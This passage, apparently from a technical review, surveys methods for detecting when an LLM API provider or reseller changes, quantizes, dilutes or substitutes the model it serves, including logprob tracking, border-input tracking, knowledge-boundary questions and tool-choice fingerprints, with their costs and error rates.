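With only five models, the intervals are wide, and those for logprob tracking and the algebra test overlap. Logprob tracking's average lead over the algebra test is therefore uncertain, but it sends only 28 input tokens per comparison, while the algebra test sends about 210,000.

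The yearly costs assume hourly monitoring at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the prices the researchers used for GPT-4.1. They cover one request per prompt each hour, so collecting ten new answers to a prompt takes ten hours. A customer who wanted ten new answers every hour would pay ten times as much, which is only about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking. Some services don't accept requests for such short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

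The results for each strength of change are more informative than the average. In the pruning experiments, Model Equality Testing reached an AUROC of 0.9 only when half the weights were pruned. The algebra questions reached it with one weight in 16 pruned, and logprob tracking with one in 1,024, the weakest pruning in the benchmark. Logprob tracking also reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

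### Why LoRA is harder to detect

None of the three tests did well on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that needs few resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a weight matrix. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA each moved the weights of the smallest Qwen model. One ordinary step moved them by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and one LoRA step by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. LoRA needed 256 steps to move the weights as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one.

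Their explanation is geometric. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of simple components with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and its overall size is the square root of Σσ_i². A LoRA update of rank *k* has room for only *k* components. If it approximates the full update as well as it can, its size is

√(σ₁² + … + σ_k²)

which is smaller than the full update whenever the full update has more than *k* components. TinyChange uses *k* = 8.

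This explains only part of the gap. The weight matrices in that Qwen model have at most 896 components, so even if all were equally strong, keeping eight would shrink the update by a factor of at most √(896/8), or about 11. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the training settings. TinyChange applies LoRA only to the attention layers and uses the same very low learning rate for both methods, though practitioners usually choose a higher one for LoRA. LoRA updates in commercial use may therefore be easier to detect than those in the benchmark.

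### Border inputs

Most endpoints do not return logprobs, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs only the output text but is almost as sensitive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

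When a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by *d*, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/T)), where T is the temperature. If the scores are tied, this is 50% at any temperature. If a small update then moves the scores apart by 0.01, the probability at temperature 1 rises to only 50.25%, a change that would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to get two different answers now almost always gets the same one.

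A low temperature instead makes a small change harder to detect if one token is already well ahead. With scores one point apart, the model picks the higher-scoring token 99.995% of the time at temperature 0.1, and an update that moves the gap by 0.01 makes no visible difference.

The paper makes this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on the change only through this ratio, and the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to its square:

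SNR² = (1/T²) × *h*ᵀ *J*ᵀ Σ *J* *h*

Here *h* is the direction in which the update moves the weights, *J* converts a movement of the weights into a movement of the token scores, and Σ describes how much the model's answers vary at temperature T. With two tokens the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)δ²/T², where *p* is the probability of one of them and δ measures how strongly the update moves the gap between their scores. The values of SNR² are then:

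| Temperature | Tied scores | Scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 δ² | 0.20 δ² |
| 0.1 | 25 δ² | 0.0045 δ² |
| 0.01 | 2,500 δ² | below 10⁻³⁹ δ² |

Whether the scores are tied hardly matters at temperature 1, but it matters a great deal at lower temperatures. Dividing by T² magnifies any change in the scores. If one token leads, however, the variation in the answers shrinks exponentially as T falls, faster than 1/T² grows.

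The phase-transition theorem covers any number of tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, SNR² falls to zero if a single token has the highest score. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, SNR² grows without bound unless the update moves all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which almost no update does. The theorem holds whatever the model's weights are, so a customer who can't see them can still use it.

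In theory, exact ties should never occur, because scores are real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they found to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to random variation between identical requests. This variation makes logprobs noisy, but the search depends on it. At temperature zero, a server that always added numbers in the same order would resolve a tie the same way every time, and the search would find no border inputs.

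### Finding them

The search for border inputs sends thousands of very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In the laboratory, 20,000 prompts per model yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or one for every 50 to 570 requests. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one border input on about three-quarters of them.

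Trying each prompt up to three times takes the fewest requests, though only slightly fewer than trying each twice. Suppose a fraction *f* of all prompts are border inputs with an even tie. Finding one takes an expected 4/*f* requests if the search tries each prompt twice, and 4/*f* − 2/3 if it tries each up to three times and stops as soon as the answers differ. With *f* at 1%, these come to 400 and 399.3. Trying each prompt up to four times raises the expected number to 456, and a fourth attempt reduces the total only if more than three-quarters of prompts are border inputs.

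The customer has to repeat the search for each endpoint. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model (odds ratio 1.07). The odds ratio was 2.40 between two providers of the same model.

OLMo 2 began every answer with the same token, so the researchers used the second token instead. If a model reasons before it answers, the method works only when the endpoint shows the start of that reasoning. Two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock hid it, so the researchers could not monitor them this way.

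### How many answers are enough

The theory suggests a simple rule for detecting a change. The customer records which tokens a border input produces at baseline and later reports a change if a new token appears or a recorded one is missing.

Suppose two tokens are evenly tied, and a baseline of 50 answers contains both. If the customer collects three new answers from an unchanged model, all three will be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, and the rule will raise a false alarm. With eight new answers the probability falls to 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. In general, the chance that *n* answers leave out at least one of *k* tied tokens is at most

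*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*

With three tied tokens, the customer needs 15 new answers to bring this below 1%.

Missed changes are much less of a problem. If an update breaks the tie so that only one of the two tokens remains, the rule misses it only if all 50 baseline answers were that token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. The paper also proves that no other rule can do much better. With two tied tokens and *n* answers on each side, the false-positive and false-negative rates of any test add up to at least 1/2^(*n*+1), which is about 6% for three answers.

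Applying the same rule to several border inputs would cause more false alarms. With five prompts and three new answers to each, an unchanged model would trigger at least one alarm 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Several prompts are still useful, because an update may break the tie on one prompt but barely disturb it on another. In the laboratory, asking five prompts ten times each worked better than asking one prompt 50 times, at the same cost.

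Chauvin and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's frequency. When two tokens are evenly tied, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average over five prompts is about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if every tie has collapsed to one token. An unchanged model reaches 0.5 only when the three answers to each of the five prompts are identical by chance, which happens once in 1,024 tests.

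The distance also works better when ties are uneven. If the model answers a border input with the same token 90% of the time, three new answers will agree 73% of the time, and the yes-or-no rule will raise an alarm whenever they do. When all three are the common token, the distance is only 0.1. The distance is also continuous, so the customer can adjust the alarm threshold, which is necessary for calculating an AUROC.

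### B3IT's results

The researchers tested B3IT on nine models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They extended TinyChange to fine-tuning runs of up to 4,096 steps and to much weaker noise and pruning, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the logprob paper. They settled on five prompts with three new answers to each. At this setting, hourly monitoring costs $2.2 a year and the AUROC was 0.9.

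At the same cost, the best of the other text-only tests was a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, which the researchers created for the comparison. It reached 0.61, and reaching 0.88 took $67 a year. Logprob tracking still did slightly better than B3IT. The prices of $2.2 for B3IT and $0.14 for logprob tracking overstate the difference in cost, because the B3IT price covers a full set of 15 requests every hour and the logprob tracking price covers a single request.

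B3IT's AUROC for detecting one step of fine-tuning was 0.87, which means that an unchanged model gets a higher change score than a fine-tuned one in about 13% of random pairings. That is too many mistakes for an alarm based on one test, but an update normally stays in place, so a customer can keep testing to see whether the distance stays high. In live monitoring, the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

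In theory, as the temperature falls towards zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, and the number at exactly zero should equal that limit. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports, from 93 endpoints, that for many providers it does not. Some services may have special code for temperature zero, but Chauvin has no firm explanation. B3IT normally runs at exactly zero, so the evidence that it works comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

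### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so the customer doesn't have to search for probes and can compare different providers' fingerprints directly. They present this as an advantage over B3IT, whose border inputs may stop working after a change. B3IT would then need a new search, but on the inexpensive endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, finding the border inputs and recording a baseline cost less than half a cent each.

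Stability Monitor uses 800 requests per fingerprint, over 50 times as many as a B3IT test needs. Leshin and colleagues embed only the first token of each answer, so they can usually limit each answer to about ten tokens. Collecting a fingerprint typically takes ten minutes, but can take several hours if the provider limits the rate of requests. When the accumulated evidence of a change passes a threshold, the system records the change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline, which produces a log of stable periods separated by changes.

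To validate Stability Monitor, the researchers hosted a model on their own server and used the monitor to fingerprint it every hour. After a few fingerprints, they made one change to the server and left the monitor running.

| Planted change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
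| Quantization | Qwen2.5 14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The change of serving software did not alter the weights, so detecting it immediately is a success only for a customer who wants to know about software changes. The 8-bit result is more impressive, but it comes from a single model, and Model Equality Testing's success at detecting 8-bit versions had varied widely between models.

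The monitor raised no false alarms before or after any of the changes. This is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because the runs were short. A test with a false-positive rate of 10% would still raise no alarms in 20 comparisons about 12% of the time.

Detecting the temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests. Such a small shift barely alters the answers: if two tokens have scores one point apart, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises from 81% to 84%. At one fingerprint every four hours, a more typical pace for live use, detection would have taken three days. Logprob tracking would not detect the change, because logprobs describe the model at temperature 1 whatever temperature the service uses to pick its answers.

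A temperature change is even harder to detect if it affects only some of the requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated a 30% dilution of a Qwen model and applied a betting test that could use up to 200 answers. The test detected a substitute of a different size from the same family after 28 answers on average, and a different model after 68, with a success rate above 99% in both cases. When only the temperature differed, it raised an alarm in 0.95% of runs, compared with 0.45% for unaltered endpoints.

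### What planted changes cannot show

A planted change shows how a test responds to that change, and the researchers choose which changes to plant. TinyChange includes neither quantization nor system prompt edits, although Chauvin and colleagues list both among the changes providers might make. It does include random pruning and added noise, which are easy to apply at different strengths but which a host has little reason to use. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues cover quantized models and hidden prompts, but only for models that the customer can run locally.

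Logprob tracking, B3IT and Stability Monitor all normally use only the first token of an answer, and none of their experiments included a planted change that affects only later tokens. A provider could make such a change at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends an answer, to shorten the model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare because most realistic changes involve the weights and should also affect the first token. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

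The comparisons without a planted change were also artificial. In the logprob experiments, the researchers reproduced the effect of other users' requests, but only on one type of processor and one version of the serving software. Answers from a commercial endpoint with mixed hardware may vary more from hour to hour, so a threshold chosen in the laboratory could produce more false alarms than expected.

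Results from different teams are hard to compare because each planted its own changes and chose its own measure of success. Chauvin and colleagues report AUROC, while Leshin and colleagues report the number of fingerprints until detection. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes common definitions for the types of fault to plant, the delay before detection, and a detector's coverage and accuracy. It is an early draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards.

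The models were also far smaller than those that paid services often run. TinyChange has been run on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model named in Stability Monitor's validation had 14 billion. Outsiders cannot prune a closed model or add noise to its weights, so experiments on commercial models mostly swap one model for another.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) substituted one model for another, using 16 current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their test repeatedly prompts an endpoint to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each option with how often a trusted reference does. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across all 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, at an estimated cost of less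 than five cents per audit. This is good evidence that behavioural tests work on large commercial models, but a complete swap is a much bigger change than one step of fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues also changed the configuration while keeping the model the same, and for some models even a minor change made the test reject the endpoint.

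## Experiments that identify which model is answering

A customer who suspects a reseller wants to know whether the endpoint serves the advertised model and, if not, which model it serves. Confirming the advertised model requires only that model's fingerprint, but identifying a substitute requires a library of fingerprints that includes the substitute's.

### Eight crafted queries

Pasquini and colleagues offer several reasons why some models, as Section 1 mentioned, give the wrong name when asked what they are. Few models can correctly state their own name, and those that can usually give only the family, so a small Llama and a large one give the same answer. Developers often fine-tune models on text from OpenAI's models, and those models may then identify themselves as ChatGPT. A host can also put a false name in the hidden system prompt.

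LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight queries. Its developers collected about 50 promising queries, including harmful requests (which models refuse in different words), ethical questions and sentences that mix languages, then used a search to choose the eight that worked best together. A question can help even if a model answers it wrongly, as long as the model gives the same wrong answer consistently. The most useful question of this kind was "Who created you?" LLMmap converts each query and answer into numbers with an embedding model and passes them to a small neural network. In 2024, it picked the right one of 42 model versions 95.3% of the time, under system prompts and settings that were not used in its training. With only the first three queries, it was right about 90% of the time.

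A second version of LLMmap stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It recognised models added this way 81% of the time, which is the more relevant figure now that most of the original 42 models are out of date. A host can easily recognise a fixed set of queries. When the researchers simulated a host that altered its answers to two kinds of query, accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when they switched to other kinds.

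### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used these biases to fingerprint 165 models on OpenRouter. The ten tasks included picking a number, a letter, a colour, an animal and a city, and flipping a coin. Each task was written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 prompts. Most models answered every prompt 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

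The fingerprint is the set of answer frequencies for each prompt. To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two models' answer frequencies for one prompt. H is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common, as when one always outputs 42 and the other 47. For the coin of section 2, with 90% heads at the baseline and 70% later, the divergence is 0.722 − (0.469 + 0.881)/2, or about 0.047. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all prompts.

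Bruckner split each model's answers into halves. On a typical prompt, the divergence was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models.

### What an equal error rate means for one audit

An auditor accepts the advertised name if the distance from the reference is below some threshold. A higher threshold rejects fewer genuine models but accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally frequent. Bruckner estimated it from 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of one model with another:

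| Prompts used | Requests per audit | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The chance that a rejected endpoint is serving the wrong model depends on how common substitution is as well as on the 7.3% equal error rate, so it is not simply 92.7%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute. The full set of prompts would flag about 93 of them, along with 66 of the 900 honest endpoints, so only 58% of the flags would be correct. If just 10 of the 1,000 served a substitute, only 11% of the flags would be correct. A pass is much more informative. In the first case, fewer than 1% of the endpoints that pass would be serving a substitute.

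The 7.3% rate is uncertain because it represents only 12 models in 165 genuine comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 12%. The comparisons were also easier than many real audits. Most of the impostors were unrelated to the model they stood in for, whereas a host that wanted to save money might choose a smaller model from the same family. The two halves of each model's answers also came from the same mix of hosts over the same period. When Bruckner took the reference from one host and tested another, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Repeating the audit would not correct this kind of error, because the host's software would shift the answers the same way each time.

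The method also requires the model to answer without reasoning first, so Bruckner excluded OpenAI's o-series and other models where customers cannot switch reasoning off.

### What the same answers reveal about lineage

Bruckner also guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour. The guess was right for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the collection, compared with 18.4% for guessing by family size. The method worked best for the GLM and Mistral families. Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from DeepSeek V3, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, probably because heavy further training had overwritten the behaviour it inherited.

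LLMmap does not solve this problem either. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to match derived models with their parents, which is harder than the task it was built for, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases. One-word answers can suggest candidates for a model's parent, but the provenance test in section 1, which uses unrelated control models, supports a claim of descent better.

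### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, uses facts instead of random choices. Most large models know the boiling point of water, so asking for it cannot distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, a model guesses differently each time. KBF uses questions between these extremes, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which one model answers the same way every time and others answer differently. A consistent error is as useful as a correct answer, because the test checks whether the endpoint gives the same answer as the genuine model.

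The researchers compared common, borderline and very obscure questions on four models. On borderline questions, the genuine model repeated its recorded answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave that answer 44% to 79% of the time. On common questions, other models gave the same answer as the genuine model 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure questions, the genuine model repeated its own answer less than half the time.

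KBF finds its questions by asking the genuine model, through its official service:

1. The model proposes numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry, astronomy and programming, and the auditor turns each into a short question.
2. The model answers each question once at temperature 0 and twice at temperature 0.7. The auditor keeps the question only if all three answers agree, within a tolerance set for the field (3 °C for boiling points, an exact match for chromosome counts).
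3. A small, cheap model, normally Qwen3.5-9B, answers the same questions, and the auditor drops those on which it gives the same answer as the genuine model.

Each filter improved detection. In audits of 200 questions enrolled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test detected DeepSeek-V3.2 as a substitute in 95 of 100 runs with both filters and in 38 without the cheap model. With questions enrolled for GPT-5.4, detection of Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99 runs to 49 when the researchers dropped the requirement that the three answers agree.

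The genuine model sometimes changes its answer, even to a carefully chosen question. The auditor therefore asks it the whole set again and counts the mismatches. KBF uses this count to calculate a 99% upper confidence bound on the genuine model's mismatch rate, roughly the highest rate that could plausibly have produced so few mismatches. It flags an endpoint only if the endpoint has significantly more mismatches, at the 5% level, than that rate would predict.

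GPT-5.4, for example, differed from its recorded answers on 5 of 317 questions (1.6%). The upper bound on this rate is then about 4.1%, and the test flags an endpoint with at least 20 mismatches (6.3%). The margin is wider for less consistent models, such as GLM-4.7-Flash, whose answers were inconsistent on 16.2% of its questions.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models in three price tiers. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the same tier as the advertised model or a cheaper one. KBF detected all 155 such substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 retests of genuine models. The differences were often very large. For example, GPT-4.1-nano missed 72% to 79% of the answers recorded for flagship models.

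KBF detected 72 of 85 substitutions in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one. A stronger model can correctly recall many of a weaker model's borderline facts, so it matches more of the recorded answers. Hosts have little reason to make this swap.

In September 2026, the researchers enrolled new questions for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and again had no false alarms. With zero false alarms in 44 retests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%.

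The questions are cheap to replace. Enrolling six flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and an audit, which sends ten questions per request, cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Each auditor can keep a private set of questions and change it often, so a host is less likely to recognise an audit. In a smaller test with five models, the researchers had a cheap model rewrite the questions in everyday language and sent them one at a time. KBF still detected all ten substitutions without a false alarm.

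To detect dilution, KBF runs its questions twice and compares the mismatches in each batch of ten with those of the genuine model. In simulations that reused stored answers, it reached 95% power when a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes of similar quality had to handle 22% to 55% of requests for KBF to reach the same power.

### Random strings and a budget set in advance

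The betting test in section 3 that could use up to 200 answers belongs to IRIS, the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. IRIS, like Bruckner's method, relies on the inability of language models to choose at random, but it also asks for whole strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits. It reduces each string to 179 numbers, which describe, for instance, how often each symbol occurs, which symbols follow each other and how long the runs are. From labelled strings, a classifier learns to estimate the probability that a given model in the library produced a given string. Each answer from the endpoint gets a score,

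*s*(*y*) = −log P(advertised model | *y*)

which is high when the answer looks unlike the advertised model's.

IRIS can estimate how many answers an audit will need before it sends the endpoint a single request. If the endpoint uses a substitute for every request, the auditor averages the scores of *m* answers. The chance that this average ranks an honest endpoint as more suspicious than a substituted one (1 minus the AUROC) falls roughly exponentially as *m* grows:

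1 − AUROC(*m*) ≈ exp(*a* − *I* *m*)

A pilot on the library's own models, using up to four answers at a time, estimates *a* and *I*. Suppose the error is 20% with one answer and halves with each further answer. The error is then 1.25% with five answers and 0.6% with six, so an auditor who wants it below 1% needs six. Fixing the number of answers in advance also avoids the early-stopping problem described in section 2. In a test on six Qwen3 models, with an average of about nine answers per audit, using the pilot to set the number for each pair reached the target for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair used the same number.

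### Detecting and measuring dilution

If ε is the share of requests that a host sends to another model, the mixture from section 1 becomes

Q_ε = (1 − ε) P + ε R

where P is the advertised model's distribution of answers and R is the substitute's. An average over all the answers would dilute the evidence, so IRIS counts "tells", which are answers with a score above a threshold that the genuine model rarely exceeds. If a share *q* of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* requests is at least

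1 − (1 − ε*q*)^*m*

Suppose one request in ten goes to another model and every answer from that model reveals the substitution. The chance that an auditor sees no such answer in *m* requests is 0.9^*m*, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 29. If only half of the substitute's answers reveal it, the auditor needs 59 requests to get below 5%.

This calculation assumes that the genuine model never produces a tell. If 1% of its answers are tells, an honest endpoint has about a 25% chance of producing at least one tell across 29 requests. To flag an endpoint on a single tell and keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor must know that the genuine model's rate is below about 0.17%. Showing this takes roughly 1,700 answers from the genuine model without a single tell. Halving the diluted share doubles the number of requests needed when tells separate the models this cleanly, and quadruples it when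 the models overlap more.

The large-scale experiment used a more cautious rule. It first measured how often the genuine model produced tells, then flagged an endpoint if 80 answers contained significantly more. The researchers built diluted streams from real answers by 17 models on OpenRouter, which gave 272 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. They excluded 54 pairings in which the substitute's answers were too rarely tells. Power on the rest was:

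| Share of requests replaced | Substitute in the library | Substitute not in the library |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

At 30% dilution, IRIS's test reached a power of at least 0.95 on 64% of the qualifying pairings, or 51% of all 272. At 10% dilution, 80 requests gave a power of only 0.30, although 29 would be enough in the ideal case. Of the 54 excluded pairings, 48 involved five advertised models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a customer of one of these may get little protection from IRIS.

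The mean false-positive rate was 0.017. It was zero for most pairings but 0.557 for one. A stricter calculation reduced the mean to 0.0065 and the worst case to 0.39, but also reduced power at 30% dilution from 0.85 to 0.78.

Planned request budgets were also less reliable for dilution. To reach 90% power at 30% dilution, the plans set an average of 112 requests. The audits averaged 73% power and reached the target on only 17.8% of the pairings. The plans used about 33 calibration answers per pairing, too few to estimate the rate of tells well.

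IRIS can also estimate how much traffic the host replaced. If *f* is the share of tells in the audit, and α and *q* are the shares for the genuine model and the substitute, then

ε ≈ (*f* − α) / (*q* − α)

Suppose 16 of 80 answers are tells, so *f* is 20%. If α is 5% and *q* is 65%, the estimated share is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. If the substitute is unknown, the auditor can set *q* to its highest possible value, 1, and conclude that the share is probably at least 0.15/0.95, or 16%.

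In the 17-model experiment, the estimates were off by about 0.04 per pairing on average, but a single audit can be less accurate. The researchers also sent live requests through OpenRouter and diluted three of the streams at 30% with substitutes from the library. IRIS flagged all three and estimated the dilution at 26%, 30% and 43%. It also passed an honest stream. A fourth diluted stream, whose substitute was not in the library, was borderline at 80 requests and took at least 160 to flag reliably.

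### Ordinary replies and tool calls

*API-TAIL*, whose scoring method is described in section 2, uses ordinary requests and needs no special probes. The requests include real user conversations, programming tasks and mathematics. Its signal is similar to that of the rank-based test because both score replies with a local copy of the advertised model. With 200 requests, it detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at a dilution of 5% with a power of 0.56 to 0.96. An audit costs at most $0.16 in provider charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

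API-TAIL needs the local copy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it works only for models with downloadable weights. When the researchers kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, power on one set of long replies fell from 0.69 to 0.08, because the informative words ranked lower.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the tools it chooses rather than the text it writes. Many models now work as agents that call outside tools to send an email or book a meeting, and some services return only the tool call. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. It shuffles the tools each time and gives them descriptions of similar length, so that neither order nor description length decides the choice. The fingerprint is how often the model picks each tool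 across 20 tasks, with 50 requests per task. The test compares these frequencies with the reference model's using MMD and a permutation test.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. It also separated all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. It still distinguished all 66 pairs among 12 models when random strings replaced the tools' names, so the models' preferences among tools do not depend only on familiar brand names. It did equally well with reworded descriptions.

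The main argument for using tool choice as a signal is that a host's hidden system prompt changes it less than it changes the model's wording. Wang and colleagues added three system prompts to each of five unaltered models. AgentProv wrongly rejected 1 of the 15 combinations, the rank-based test rejected 8, and Model Equality Testing rejected 10. The sample is small, and all five models had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

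Like other tests based on MMD, AgentProv is poor at detecting dilution. With GPT-4o mini standing in for GPT-4o, AgentProv raised an alarm when the substitute handled 60% of requests but not 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the substitute had to handle 70%.

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Requests per audit | What the auditor needs | Share replaced that it can detect | Can it name the substitute? |
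|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | Stored signatures | All | If it is in the library |
| One-word answers | 120 to 600 | Fingerprint from a trusted service | All | Nearest model or family on record |
| KBF | Roughly 10 to 70, doubled for dilution | Official service | 15% to 55% | No |
| IRIS | 80 | Official service and samples from other models | About 30% | If it is in the library |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Downloaded weights | About 10% | No |
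| AgentProv | 1,000 | Official service or downloaded weights | 60% to 70% | No |

The shares come from different models and substitutes, so they are only a rough guide to which designs are more sensitive. Cost hardly matters for a single audit, since even AgentProv's 1,000 requests cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

Fang and colleagues tested several of the designs on the same models. In 16 retests of genuine models, KBF raised no false alarms, IRIS raised four and LLMmap raised five. They then gave five models different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. KBF detected all 60 substitutions with no false alarms in 30 trials. IRIS detected 48 with six false alarms, and LLMmap detected 46 with 19.

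KBF's developers ran this comparison, and some of the conditions favoured KBF. They had calibrated IRIS at temperature 1 but tested it at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, where answers vary less and random strings carry different information. KBF selects questions whose answers stay the same at different temperatures. The result is still relevant to a customer whose reseller ignores the requested temperature.

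KBF has the best evidence so far for checking a closed model bought through a reseller, provided the customer can also reach the developer's own service. API-TAIL is the stronger choice for an open model when the suspected dilution is around 10%. Neither method identifies the substitute model, but IRIS does. Given 32 answers from a single model, IRIS picked the right one of 17 commercial models 98% of the time.

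The name given to a substitute model is less reliable if that model may be missing from the library. IRIS has a check for unfamiliar models, but it marked only 19% of their answers as coming from outside the library, and it wrongly marked 4% of answers from models inside it. IRIS can therefore correctly detect that an endpoint is not serving the advertised model and still name the wrong substitute. An auditor can check the name by comparing the endpoint with a reference for the named model.

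## Conditions under which fingerprints give wrong verdicts

An unchanged model can answer identical requests differently, and researchers disagree about how badly this noise undermines fingerprinting.

### The dispute over noise

In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested most of the available methods on quantized models, with largely negative results. For four open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, they trained classifiers to distinguish the original from two 8-bit versions, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier is about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models of one series.

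Benchmark scores did little to distinguish the full-precision version of Llama 3 70B from the 8-bit version. On MMLU, the full-precision version scored 78.2% and the 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, so if a host doesn't disclose it, an auditor can't tell whether a low score comes from the temperature or from a substituted model.

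Model Equality Testing detected quantization less than 20% of the time on the smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantized version. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. But when the quantized version supplied only a fifth of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test would flag an honest host.

Cai and colleagues also tried exact comparison. They sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to commercial services and to local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and no answer matched exactly. Logprobs from a single model differed between two types of processor and between versions of the serving software, even for the first few tokens. The original paper illustrates this instability with plots of example answers and gives no error rate for a test based on logprobs. It still called logprobs the strongest software-based evidence,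 but the abstract of the later conference version concludes that nondeterminism prevents them from working as a test.

Chauvin and colleagues replied by treating each logprob as one draw from a distribution. Suppose a token's logprob on an unchanged endpoint varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two readings will almost never be equal, so an exact comparison will report a change that didn't happen. An update that moves the average by 0.05 is also hard to detect from one reading before and one after, because the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.042. With ten readings before and ten after, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.013, and the update is easy to detect. The planted changes in section 3 confirmed that the method works under simulated traffic.

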